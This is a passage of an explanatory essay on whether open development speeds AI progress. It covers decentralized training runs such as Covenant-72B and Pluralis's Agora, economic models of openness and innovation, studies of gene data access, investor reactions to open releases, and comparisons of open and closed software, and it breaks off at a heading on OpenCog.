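Their total for 2023, including the smaller improvements, is about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of those doublings. With a budget of 10¹⁶ calculations, which is tiny by current standards, the total might be only about 20-fold. They conclude that developers with more computing power have gained more from new algorithms than small developers have.

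The factor of 352 is the weakest part of this evidence, because it extends a line from very small models to training budgets far beyond any the study used. When the study varied the difference in slope by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. The study also stops at 2023 and has no experiments on the choice of training data, which may matter a great deal.

If the finding holds, small projects also have trouble testing for improvements that appear only at larger scale. The old and new rules for dividing a budget perform about equally well at the sizes where researchers first tested the old one. Ana could have compared them on her small model and seen no reason to switch. A swarm that gives every edit five minutes on a small model would miss such an improvement too. But a speedrun can find the many small gains that didn't depend on scale, and those should be worth about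 as much to a large lab as to a hobbyist.

Open developers did at least learn about both big changes, because Google published the Transformer in 2017 and its sister company DeepMind published the better rule in 2022. The leak share was therefore close to 1 for the two discoveries that mattered most in this study. Labs have become more secretive since then, so open developers may have to wait longer to learn about the next one.

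### Whether the world's computers add up to more

Supporters of open development argue that the labs' advantage in hardware is outweighed by the combined power of everyone else's computers. Karpathy's proposal for a swarm is a limited version of this argument. Fair Observer's opinion piece *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) goes further and claims that a network of independent contributors, training leading models outside corporate data centres, is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China.

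Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's total stock of chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, while the largest data centres held about 300,000, less than 2%. These figures don't show that most of the world's computing power is outside the labs' reach, because the total includes the labs' own chips and those of the companies that rent to them, and a lab can use several data centres.

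Volunteers have pooled much less computing power than that. Folding@home, the project Karpathy cited as a precedent, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. A leading AI data centre can put more than a hundred times as much into training. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home at its peak could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. Bitcoin is a more hopeful comparison because its mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a very large AI data centre, but the owners earn money by running it and the machines can't train language models.

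### How people train one model over the internet

Computers that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. In the simplest arrangement, each computer holds a full copy of the model, processes different text and, after every batch, sends the others its proposed change to each weight. Inside a data centre, this takes very little time. Over a home connection that uploads about 60 megabits a second, one exchange for DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days. Epoch AI estimates that the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

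Developers greatly reduce this by exchanging changes less often. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each computer can train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, with a small loss of quality. Developers can also send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits, and save the rest for a later exchange.

Covenant-72B combined these methods in the largest well-documented run so far. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) reports that each participant trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were therefore busy about 94.5% of the time. Anyone with the right hardware could join and earn rewards through the Bittensor blockchain.

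Paying strangers to train a model requires checking that they did the work. The organisers' software applied a participant's changes to the model and measured whether this lowered the loss on a small sample of text. To catch people who copied others' work, it compared the change in loss on text assigned to that participant with the change on other text. On average, 24 participants were submitting changes at any time, and the software used changes from about 17 of them.

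The finished model was roughly as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B from July 2023. It was trained on about half as much text, and it did better on two of seven tests and slightly or somewhat worse on the other five. That is impressive for a group of strangers on ordinary internet connections, but closed labs had made almost three more years of progress by then.

Each participant's hardware had to hold the whole model, and the organisers expected each to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Seventeen participants with eight each would have 136 chips, whereas Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s.

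Pluralis Research let people take part with much cheaper hardware by giving each of them only a slice of the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divided a model into seven stages and passed each piece of text through one computer per stage. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, and the system routed work around those that disappeared. *Agora* reports 330 contributing computers, most with consumer graphics cards, although Fair Observer wrote that thousands of chips took part. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have.

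| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report published | December 2024 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens of training text | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Total calculations | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Participants | Up to 14 at once | About 17 at once | 330 in total |
| Main hardware | H100s | B200s | Consumer graphics cards |

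(The totals use the common estimate of six calculations per weight per token. INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect, admitted only approved participants.)

0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, and promises to publish a retrained version. The number of weights doesn't show how much training the model received. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a far larger model on the network that produced Covenant-72B.

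### How far behind these runs are

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used a similar amount to those internet runs, and Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so the gap with the newest closed models is probably larger.

The computing used to train models over the internet has grown about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. However, much of its growth came from a tiny starting point. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had 15 months earlier, a growth rate of about five times a year, the same as the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing.

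Epoch AI thinks developers can largely overcome the limits on bandwidth, but that gathering enough computers will be harder. It expects networks to have room to grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade. Larger networks also waste more computing. With DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight is roughly like losing a third of the computing. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result.

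Closed labs can use these methods too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that low-communication training helps both volunteers and large companies that want to combine data centres in different places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a training run that would spread 10 gigawatts of computing over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A company with faster connections and better chips can more easily apply whatever volunteers learn about training over slow connections.

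A model that anyone can help to train isn't necessarily open. In Pluralis's system, no participant ever holds all the weights. Avraham and colleagues describe an extension that would prevent anyone from extracting the full set, so nobody could fork the model and its value would stay with the people who trained it.

Karpathy's swarm avoids most of these difficulties because its members don't train one model together. Each runs small experiments alone and sends in an edit of a few lines, so a slow connection hardly matters. Some other work can also be split among distant computers. Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers around the world to generate practice answers for its reasoning model INTELLECT-2, while separate machines did the training. It trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place.

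Labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a swarm that ran experiments well could replace a large part of what a lab pays for. Somebody would still need to train a large model with the results. If the swarm publishes them, the lab with the most chips can train that model first.

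## What openness does to the incentive to invest

The earlier model of copying assumed that a closed lab makes 4 units of discoveries a year whatever the open side does. But a company that expects rivals to copy its discoveries may spend less on research. Openness could then slow the whole field, including the rivals who copy.

Suppose a company can spend $10 million to find a method that would earn it $30 million if nobody else had it. If four rivals copy the method immediately, competition pushes prices down, and each of the five companies might earn only $1 million. Customers would benefit from the lower prices, but no company will spend $10 million to earn $1 million, so nobody looks for the method.

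Economists often trace this argument to Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in 1942 that the profits of companies with market power pay for innovation. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow explained why companies invest too little in knowledge that others can use for free. He proposed that governments and other non-commercial bodies pay for more research.

### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom applied this reasoning to AI. In the short term, he expected more openness to speed up AI progress, because releasing existing code and ideas lets more people use them at little cost. He thought the effect would be small, since so much was already public in 2017.

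Bostrom was unsure whether openness would help or hinder AI progress over a period long enough for new research. He considered a law or social norm that pushes every developer to share. Each would lose some of the profit from its discoveries, but not all of it, because copying takes time and the discoverer has a head start. The discoverer may also own something that the discovery makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore can still dig up its own ore even if other companies copy the technique. Researchers also like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a lab that lets them publish can hire better people.

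Sharing also reduces waste, because researchers at different companies duplicate less of each other's work and spend less time negotiating over patents. Bostrom concluded that there may be no general answer to whether a rule of openness speeds up progress. He added that people might be better off even if it slowed progress slightly, because they would get existing technology more cheaply. A large slowdown would probably outweigh that benefit.

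He was more optimistic about a single developer that chooses to share. Its decision doesn't stop other companies from profiting from their own secrets, so they have less reason to cut their research. He thought such sharing would plausibly speed up progress, especially if the developer worked on theory or methods rather than on a product that competes with commercial ones.

However, Bostrom assumed that the developer would otherwise have spent the lost income on something that doesn't affect technology. That may be true of a wealthy donor, but an AI lab that loses $1 billion in sales by releasing its weights will probably buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers. His conclusion therefore fits a non-profit like the Allen Institute better than a company that puts its revenue back into research.

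### When free inventions drive out paid ones

Bostrom also cites a model in which free inventions can slow growth. In *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation*, Saint-Paul (2002) models an economy where companies invent products for profit and philanthropists invent others and give away the designs. Each company has a monopoly on the products it invents, but anyone can make the free ones, so competition pushes their price down to the cost of production.

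Saint-Paul models philanthropists who give away their inventions, and he assumes they are extra people who take nothing from the rest of the economy. Their work always raises growth at first. But customers gradually shift their spending to the cheaper products based on these free inventions, so companies earn less from new inventions and pay for less research. In the long run, the economy can lose more commercial inventions than it gains free ones.

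Saint-Paul calculates that free inventions lower growth whenever companies charge less than about 70% above the cost of production. A software company may well charge more than that, but even then free inventions may not raise growth. In one of his examples, the economy grows by 1% a year without philanthropists, who give their inventions away. His formula implies that every group of philanthropists 1% as large as the paid workforce lowers that rate by 0.38 percentage points. He expects a larger drop if they design products to suit themselves, copy what companies already sell, or would otherwise have done paid work.

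But the model leaves out the main advantage that people claim for open AI. In the model, every new product makes the next one easier to invent, but a free product helps other inventors no more than a monopolist's does. In Ana's project, Chen can build on her edit because he can read it.

Saint-Paul shows in *Information Sharing and Cumulative Innovation in Business Networks* that a company can gain by publishing an invention if it expects others to improve it. Under some conditions, a whole network of companies will share everything, even if nobody threatens to punish those that don't.

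### When copying speeds up invention

*Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) explains how copying can even make the inventor richer. In the paper's model, each invention builds on the one before, as the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc and Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus. Companies take different approaches to the next step, so two companies are more likely to find it than one.

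In a simplified version with invented numbers, each attempt at a step costs a company $1 million, and a successful step is worth $10 million. One company succeeds half the time, so if two try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If no attempt succeeds, the sequence ends. When the companies may copy each other, both sell every invention and each gets half its value.

If there is only one step to take, the first company is better off alone. Its expected profit is then $4 million (half of $10 million, minus the $1 million cost), compared with $2.75 million with a rival that copies it. But a company working alone completes only one step on average before it fails, while two companies together complete three. Over the whole sequence, the first company can expect $8 million alone and $11 million with the rival.

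The result depends on how much of the value is left after copying. If competition also lowers prices, each company gets less than half.

| Each company's share of the value | Steps completed on average | First company's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no copying, so one company works alone) | 1 | $8 million |
| 50% | 3 | $11 million |
| 30% | 3 | $5 million |
| 15% | 0 | $0 |

With a share of 30%, the first company would rather ban copying, even though copying still takes the field three times as far. Below 20%, neither company finds even the first step worth paying for, which is the outcome Schumpeter and Arrow feared.

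Bessen and Maskin rule out that last case by assuming that competitors need time, special skills or equipment before they can enter the market. They also argue that an inventor with a patent will often fail to sell rivals permission to build on its work, because it doesn't know how much a rival stands to earn and may ask for too much.

In the 1980s and 1990s, American court decisions made it much easier to patent software. The companies that acquired most of these patents then reduced their research spending relative to sales. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger patent protection leads to more research, although the ratio could have fallen for other reasons.

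AI research fits some of these assumptions. Improvements build on one another, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun, and copying a large model takes many chips and several months. But Bessen and Maskin also assume that the copying company is equally able to make the next improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that people who download an open-weight model can use it but generally can't improve on it, because they lack the computing power. If so, these users reduce the leader's profit without making the next discovery much more likely.

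It also matters that the companies try different approaches. If both companies in the example tried the same thing, they would be no more likely to succeed than one company alone, and on average they would complete only one step. In the MATLAB contests, people easily converged on similar approaches when they could all see the leading entry.

Finally, Bessen and Maskin model patents and set aside inventions that a company can keep secret, but closed AI labs rely heavily on secrecy. Rivals can't build on a secret method, just as they can't build on a patented one, but they are free to use a secret method if they discover it themselves.

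### Genes and mice

The sequencing of the human genome provides better evidence of what happens when access to a discovery changes. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began sequencing human genes in 1990, and rules it adopted in 1996 required it to put its results online within 24 hours. A company called Celera began sequencing the same genes in 1999 and released its draft in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for it and negotiate a licence for any product based on it. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it, and the project finished in 2003.

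*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) measured the effect of restricting access by comparing genes Celera had held with genes it had not. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the data. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

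Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with, so Williams also tested whether research on a gene increased once Celera's restrictions ended, and whether genes that Celera had held for longer attracted less research. From all her tests, she estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The effect outlasted the restrictions, even though everyone had known they would end by 2003.

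But Williams cautions that Celera might never have sequenced the genes if it hadn't expected to profit from them. When Celera was founded in 1998, the public project aimed to finish in 2005. The project then moved its deadline up to 2003, and many observers credited competition from Celera. Celera may therefore have sped up the sequencing of the genome but slowed the work that built on it.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) examined the opposite change, from restricted to open. The chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to certain genetically engineered mice. According to the American Economic Association, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999 that removed this barrier for academics. The study treated the agreements as a natural experiment. It compared the change in research on these mice with the change in research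 on mice the agreements didn't affect, so that general growth in mouse research wouldn't distort the result.

Williams reports their estimate that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to the others. The version published in 2016 found that new researchers entered the field and explored more varied questions, which Bessen and Maskin's model depends on. Scientists also kept creating new kinds of engineered mice at least as often as before. This is some evidence that openness doesn't stop people from making the original discoveries, but academics seldom depend on selling mice for their income.

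Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019), however, found that gene patents had on average no important effect on later research or products. This held when they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. It also held when they used differences in leniency between patent examiners, which make it partly a matter of luck whether a gene is patented. One possible reason for the difference from Celera's case is that a patent has to describe the invention publicly, whereas Celera restricted access to the data itself.

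The restrictions on Celera's data resemble a closed AI lab's secrecy more closely than gene patents do. The lab is even more restrictive, because outsiders usually can't see its methods. But AI researchers can often find a different method that does the same job, whereas researchers studying a human gene can't substitute another one.

All three studies also look at what people do with an existing discovery, such as a gene or a mouse, once they have access to it, so they can't show whether investors will pay for the next, larger AI model if they expect a free one to appear soon afterwards.

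### Competing with a free model

Some people on forums about AI risk argue that good free models will slow AI progress. Advancing AI takes enormous sums of money, which investors provide mostly for profit. They have less to gain if customers can get something almost as good for free.

In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, posted in May 2024, a writer called jessicata turned this into a simple model. A company sells the only closed model, and a customer will pay the difference between what that model and the best free one are worth to them. The company's revenue is therefore

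n × m × (f(y) − f(x))

where n is the number of customers and m the number of days. The closed model cost y to train and the free model x, and f gives the daily value to a customer of a model with that training cost.

Suppose a million customers value the closed model at $3 a day and the free one at $1. If the company charges the $2 difference, it earns $200 million over 100 days. If the free model improves until customers value it at $2, the company can charge only $1 and earns $100 million. An investor would spend $150 million on the closed model in the first case but not in the second.

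A company that already has the closed model would earn another $100 million over the 100 days by upgrading to a model worth $4 a day. The gain is the same whether the free model is worth $1 or $2, because the upgrade adds $1 to what each customer will pay.

The free model affects the decision to upgrade only if it overtakes the company's existing model. Suppose the free model is worth $1 now and will jump to $3.50 after 50 days. Without the upgrade, the company earns $100 million in the first 50 days and nothing after that. With the upgrade, it earns $150 million in the first 50 days and $25 million after that. The upgrade therefore adds $75 million instead of $100 million, so the company will decide against it if it costs $90 million.

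In this economic model, free AI models never increase the incentive to build a better closed one and may reduce it. However, jessicata lists several things the economic model omits, including competition between closed companies, the prestige of releasing a good model and the help that open models give to people training closed ones. If published work helped enough to reduce the cost of the upgrade from $90 million to $60 million, the company would go ahead even though the free model had cut its revenue. Governments may also pay for AI for military or political reasons, in which case a free rival would reduce their incentive much less.

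Astral Codex Ten reports that the best open-weight models lag the best closed models by six months, which gives closed labs some protection. A temporary lead is enough if a lab earns the money for its next discovery before free models catch up.

### What investors seem to expect

Investors react to open releases. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value in one day. The large technology companies still spent more on AI in 2025 than in 2024, though they might have spent even more without open releases.

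Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tracked yields on US government bonds around 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and 2025. He followed the yields, the annual returns investors get by buying the bonds, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it.

Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to their usual trend around releases of closed models, and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference between open and closed releases was statistically clearer than the rise around open releases, which some checks couldn't distinguish from the trend. No comparable difference appeared between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese open models and others.

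One of his possible explanations is that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems. If these companies want to borrow money to do so, interest rates should rise. Under this explanation, openness increases investment, but much of the money would go into applying AI rather than discovering how to improve it. Total investment in AI could therefore rise while investment in the most advanced models fell.

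Björkegren avoids claiming this. Bond yields also depend on investors' expectations for inflation and economic growth, and open and closed releases may have coincided with different news. At most, the yields show that investors expect the two kinds of release to affect the economy differently, and they don't measure how much any lab spends on research.

### Who pays for open-weight models

OpenAI became more closed as its models became more valuable. According to Björkegren, it published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages and kept GPT-3 private. OpenAI said it was worried about misuse, but some observers noted that secrecy also let it keep more of the value its models generated. It has since published some open-weight models, called gpt-oss, alongside its closed ones.

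Meta, by contrast, became more open. In March 2023 it tried to have the leaked LLaMA weights taken down, but in July it let anyone download Llama 2. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that Meta didn't earn its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did little damage to its revenue. Its position resembled that of Bostrom's mining company, with social networks and advertising in place of the ore.

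In July 2025, Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, Meta was among more than a hundred companies that signed a letter supporting open weights. OpenAI also signed while keeping its strongest models private, so signing is weak evidence of what a company will release.

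Other companies also sell something alongside their free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Alibaba rents out computers on which customers can use its Qwen models. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its early work. Few of these developers are philanthropists of the kind Saint-Paul imagined. They can still take customers from closed labs, but they will probably stop releasing strong models if doing so no longer helps their business.

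Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that money, more than technical ability, will decide whether open models keep up. It predicts that Chinese open-weight labs will run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models will show three to nine months later. It also says that good benchmark scores are crucial to these labs because they help attract investors and users.

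The same essay predicts that new funders will emerge as governments and other organisations grow uneasy about depending on a single company for AI. These funders might pay for an open model even if it never made a profit. This is close to Arrow's remedy, but leading models now cost so much to develop that few public or charitable bodies could pay for one alone.

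## Open and closed software compared

Open and closed developers have competed in ordinary software for much longer than in language models. In *We Have No Moat*, Jim Zemlin (2025) claims that "Open source innovation has moved significantly faster than closed source innovation for decades now". Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. He gives no measurements, and his evidence is mainly that so many developers have chosen to use such software.

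People choose software for many reasons, though. A company may pick Linux because it costs nothing, or because its own engineers can alter it, even if a closed rival is improving faster. In the early 2000s a few researchers tried to compare how fast open and closed software improved, but they had only indirect measures of progress.

### Counting lines and changes

Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000), examined 96 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, released between 1994 and January 2000. Earlier research on software written inside companies suggested that programs grow more slowly as they get larger and more complicated. Godfrey and Tu expected the same of Linux, but found that its growth had sped up. X days after version 1.0, the kernel had about

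0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

lines of code, leaving out comments and blank lines. By this formula, programmers were adding about 250 lines a day at the start and about 1,100 a day after 2,000 days.

Growth slowed in percentage terms. The same formula implies that the kernel more than doubled in its first year and grew by about a third in its sixth. Godfrey and Tu also didn't measure any closed program themselves. They compared Linux with older results from other researchers, who had counted files instead of lines.

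Much of the new code made no difference to most users. Device drivers, each of which lets Linux control a piece of hardware such as a network card, made up more than 60% of the kernel. Most computers need only a few drivers, and developers keep old ones in case somebody still owns the hardware. Godfrey and Tu estimated that a working copy of Linux would include only 15% to 50% of the source files. Drivers hardly depend on one another, so many people can write them in parallel, and companies such as IBM contributed code for their own machines. Linux therefore came to run on far more hardware, which is a kind of progress, but the line count doesn't show whether the parts that everybody uses improved.

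Fast growth can also make software harder to maintain. Schach and colleagues examined 365 versions of the Linux kernel and found that the number of places where separate parts relied on the same data was growing exponentially. They warned that Linux would become hard to maintain unless it was restructured. Linux has since grown to more than 30 million lines, so the problem didn't stop its growth.

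Lines of code are a poor measure of progress even when drivers are excluded. Ana's edit to the shared language model might have changed a single number, and a programmer who replaces 1,000 clumsy lines with 100 good ones improves the program while making it smaller. Counting changes doesn't solve the problem, because a developer may submit a week's work as one change or as twenty.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb, 2000) compared Apache, an open-source program that delivers web pages, with five commercial telecommunications projects. Fielding was one of Apache's core developers.

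| Each year, a leading developer contributed | Apache | Commercial projects |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 110 | 20 to 90 |
| Lines of code | 4,300 | 5,400 to 38,600 |

Apache's developers ranked first in number of changes but last in lines of code. Mockus and colleagues said they didn't fully understand why Apache's changes were so small. They made no strong claim about who was more productive, but noted that Apache's developers were part-time volunteers.

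In *An empirical study of open-source and closed-source software products*, Paulson, Succi and Eberlein (2004) tested whether open-source programs grow faster and found that all the projects they studied grew at similar rates. The open projects added more functions (small blocks of code that each do one job), which the researchers took as a sign of creativity. They also concluded from the number of functions modified that open projects find and fix defects faster. That measure is doubtful, since a project may also modify many functions because it had more defects to fix. They found no evidence that the open programs were more modular, although modularity is one of the usual explanations for their success.

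### Defects and repairs

Defect counts come closer to measuring what users care about. Mockus and colleagues counted only reported problems that led to a change in the code.

| Defects per 1,000 lines added | Apache | Commercial projects |
|---|---|---|
| Found after release | 2.6 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Found after programmers had tested the new features | 2.6 | 5.7 to 6.9 |

Users of the commercial programs encountered far fewer defects than Apache's users, because the companies tested each complete program systematically before releasing it. Apache had no such stage, so its figures for before and after testing are the same. Before that testing, the commercial code had more than twice as many defects as Apache's. Apache's programmers may have written more careful code or reviewed each other's work more thoroughly. Apache also ran over half of the roughly seven million websites in a survey at the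 time, so its users had far more chances to run into each defect.

These ratios also depend on the measure. Per line of code, Apache had 4 to 26 times as many defects after release as the commercial programs. Per change to a file, it had 1.5 to 9 times as many.

In *The FreeBSD Project*, Dinh-Trong and Bieman repeated the study on FreeBSD, an open-source operating system with a more formal testing process than Apache's. Its defect rates were equivalent to those of the commercial projects, both before and after release. They reused the same commercial data, so the comparison still includes only four closed programs, all in telecommunications. But if two successful open projects can differ this much, how a project tests its code probably matters more than whether it publishes it.

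Defect rates describe quality at one time. Kuan (2004), in *Is Open Source Software "Better" Than Closed Source Software?*, measured the rate of progress by how quickly developers resolved users' error reports and feature requests. She compared three pairs of programs, each made up of an open and a closed program that did much the same job. The companies that owned the closed programs gave her their data on condition that she didn't name them. For each program, she estimated the chance that an unresolved report would be resolved at any given time, adjusting for its severity and urgency.

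Apache's developers resolved problem reports faster than the developers of a closed web server did. FreeBSD's developers were also faster than those of a closed operating system, except on the problems that stayed open longest. But the developers of Gnome, an open-source desktop for Linux, were slower than those of a closed rival. Kuan had data only on the Gnome reports that developers eventually fixed, which should have made Gnome look faster than it was.

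Kuan's explanation is that Apache and FreeBSD programmers were writing software for their own use, so they knew what they wanted and worked harder to get it. People who ran websites wrote Apache, for example. Gnome's founder, by contrast, wanted to help ordinary consumers, and investors paid its programmers, so it resembled a closed product. Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on one exception among three pairs, and she settled on it after seeing the results.

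A problem report can also be resolved quickly without improving the software. Mockus and colleagues found that Apache's developers resolved half of all problem reports within a day. But 85% of the 3,975 reports in their data led to no change in the program, often perhaps because the user had made a mistake or somebody had already reported the same problem. Kuan's figures for Apache come from the same public database over a similar period, so they may partly show how fast volunteers answered questions.

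### How much the crowd contributed

Almost 400 people contributed code to Apache, but the 15 most active made 83% of the changes and wrote 88% of the new lines. The work was more concentrated than in the two largest commercial projects, where the top 15 developers made 77% and 46% of the changes. Outsiders made a larger share of the repairs, about a third of the changes that followed a problem report. They contributed most by finding problems. About 3,000 people sent in reports, and only three of the 15 most frequent reporters belonged to the core group.

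So the wider community helped with debugging, as Raymond had argued, but a team small enough for any software company to hire wrote nearly all the new features. Mockus and colleagues later added Mozilla, a browser project that Netscape supported and partly staffed. They concluded from the two projects that informal coordination works for a core of at most 10 to 15 people, and that larger groups need formal rules, such as compulsory code inspections.

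Ten years of data on the Firefox browser's development also suggest that different kinds of helpers have different effects. Van Liere found that repairs took less time when more people reported bugs. They took longer when new developers joined, roughly as Brooks would have predicted, because the newcomers drew resources away from fixing bugs.

### Where open software took the lead

Open-source programs dominate some fields. Since November 2017, all 500 supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest have run Linux. Open-source compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run, have displaced many closed ones. In 2021 Intel announced that it had rebuilt its C and C++ compilers on LLVM, an open-source project, although it keeps some of its improvements private. In ordinary software, as in AI, closed developers can use open work without sharing their own.

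Open software did much worse on the desktop. Linux runs on only a few percent of desktop computers, Microsoft Office is still the standard office software, and most professional designers use Adobe's closed programs. Kuan cites Star Office as an open-source product that failed to challenge Microsoft, though it began as closed software and Sun Microsystems published its code only in 2000.

These fields differ partly in whether their users can program. A supercomputer operator can fix software that slows the machine down, but an accountant who dislikes a spreadsheet can at best describe the problem. Dinh-Trong and Bieman cite Messerschmitt's argument that open development loses its advantages when most users aren't programmers, because the developers no longer know from their own work what users need.

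Progress is also easier to measure in some kinds of software than in others. Anyone can test whether a new compiler produces correct programs and how fast they run. A developer has to watch people use a photo editor to find out whether a new menu makes it more pleasant to use. The gap in effort between writing a contribution and checking it is therefore much smaller in design software, and a project has more trouble deciding which contributions to accept.

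Corporate funding also matters, and it often goes to the same fields. A rough comparison shows how hard the causes are to separate:

| Field | Users who can program | Progress easy to measure | Much corporate funding | Open software leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web servers | Many | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Supercomputers | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compilers | Nearly all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web browsers | Few | Partly | Yes | Yes |
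| Office software | Few | No | Some | No |
| Photo editing | Few | No | Little | No |

Well-funded open-source software can succeed among people who will never read its code. Most people who browse the web can't program, yet Chrome and several of its rivals are built on Chromium, an open-source project that Google largely pays for. Android, the phone system based on Linux, is similar. But Google's employees do most of the work on Chromium, so its success is weak evidence of what volunteers can achieve.

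Funding can be fragile even where users can program, as the licence changes at MongoDB, Elastic and Redis showed.

### A better product that doesn't win

Open software's failure on the desktop doesn't prove that it was improving slowly there. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (2006), by Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Pankaj Ghemawat, models competition between Linux, which is free, and Windows, whose owner sets the price to maximise profit. In the model, an operating system becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because users find its faults and other companies write programs for it. Linux may gain more value from each user than Windows does, since its users can fix the code.

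In a simplified version with invented numbers, Windows is worth $100 to the keenest customer and Linux is worth $60. Other customers value both systems less, in even steps down to people who would pay nothing for either, and the $40 gap shrinks in proportion. Each customer buys Windows if its extra value to them is more than its price. For the keenest customer, Windows gains $1 in value for every 10% of a year's customers who choose it, and Linux gains $2.

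| Price of Windows | Customers who buy it | Revenue per 100 customers | Change in Windows's $40 lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | $1,000 | −$5 |
| $13.33 | 67% | $889 | None |
| $10 | 75% | $750 | +$2.50 |

Microsoft earns the most this year by charging $20, but at that price Linux gains $10 in value while Windows gains $5. If Microsoft cuts the price to $10, fewer people try Linux, and Windows's lead grows even though Linux still improves twice as much from each user. Even a smaller cut to $13.33, which reduces Microsoft's revenue this year by about 11%, is enough to keep Linux from catching up.

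Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat found that if Windows starts with more users and neither side has a cost advantage, Microsoft can keep its lead by planning ahead, no matter how quickly feedback from users improves Linux. Windows could lose if large buyers, such as governments or big companies, committed to Linux regardless of the price of Windows. The two researchers had servers in mind, and Linux later took the lead there. Companies such as Google had adopted it for enormous numbers of machines, which fits the exception for large, committed buyers.

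The model also shows why market share and rate of progress are hard to separate. Windows's larger user base keeps Linux from winning customers, and Linux improves more slowly because it has fewer customers.

### Famous projects and forgotten ones

Researchers have mostly studied Linux, Apache, FreeBSD and a few other well-known projects. Zhong, Yang and Keung note in *Assessing the Representativeness of Open Source Projects in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* that many studies use only a few successful projects, and that researchers have begun to criticise this practice.

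Suppose a thousand open projects start, ten attract enough contributors to improve by 30% a year, and the rest stall. A researcher who studies only those ten will report a rate of 30%, although the average across all thousand is 0.3%. Most open projects are small. In *Cave or Community?* (2002), Sandeep Krishnamurthy found that even among the 100 most active mature projects on SourceForge, then the main site for sharing code, the median project had four developers.

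The same problem affects closed software, perhaps more severely. Anyone can count the abandoned projects on a public site, but when a company cancels a product before release, outsiders may never learn that it existed. Mockus and colleagues compared one of the best open projects with fairly ordinary closed commercial ones.

A whole field may gain more from ten excellent programs that everyone can use than it loses from 990 failures. The failures matter much more to somebody who is deciding whether to open a particular project and hopes that strangers will improve it.

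The successful projects also rely heavily on paid developers. According to the Linux Foundation's 2017 report on kernel development, developers known to be unpaid made only about 8% of recent changes. Most of the others worked for companies such as Intel and Red Hat. Openness still helped, because competing companies could share the cost of one kernel without fearing that one of them would take it away.

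### OpenCog

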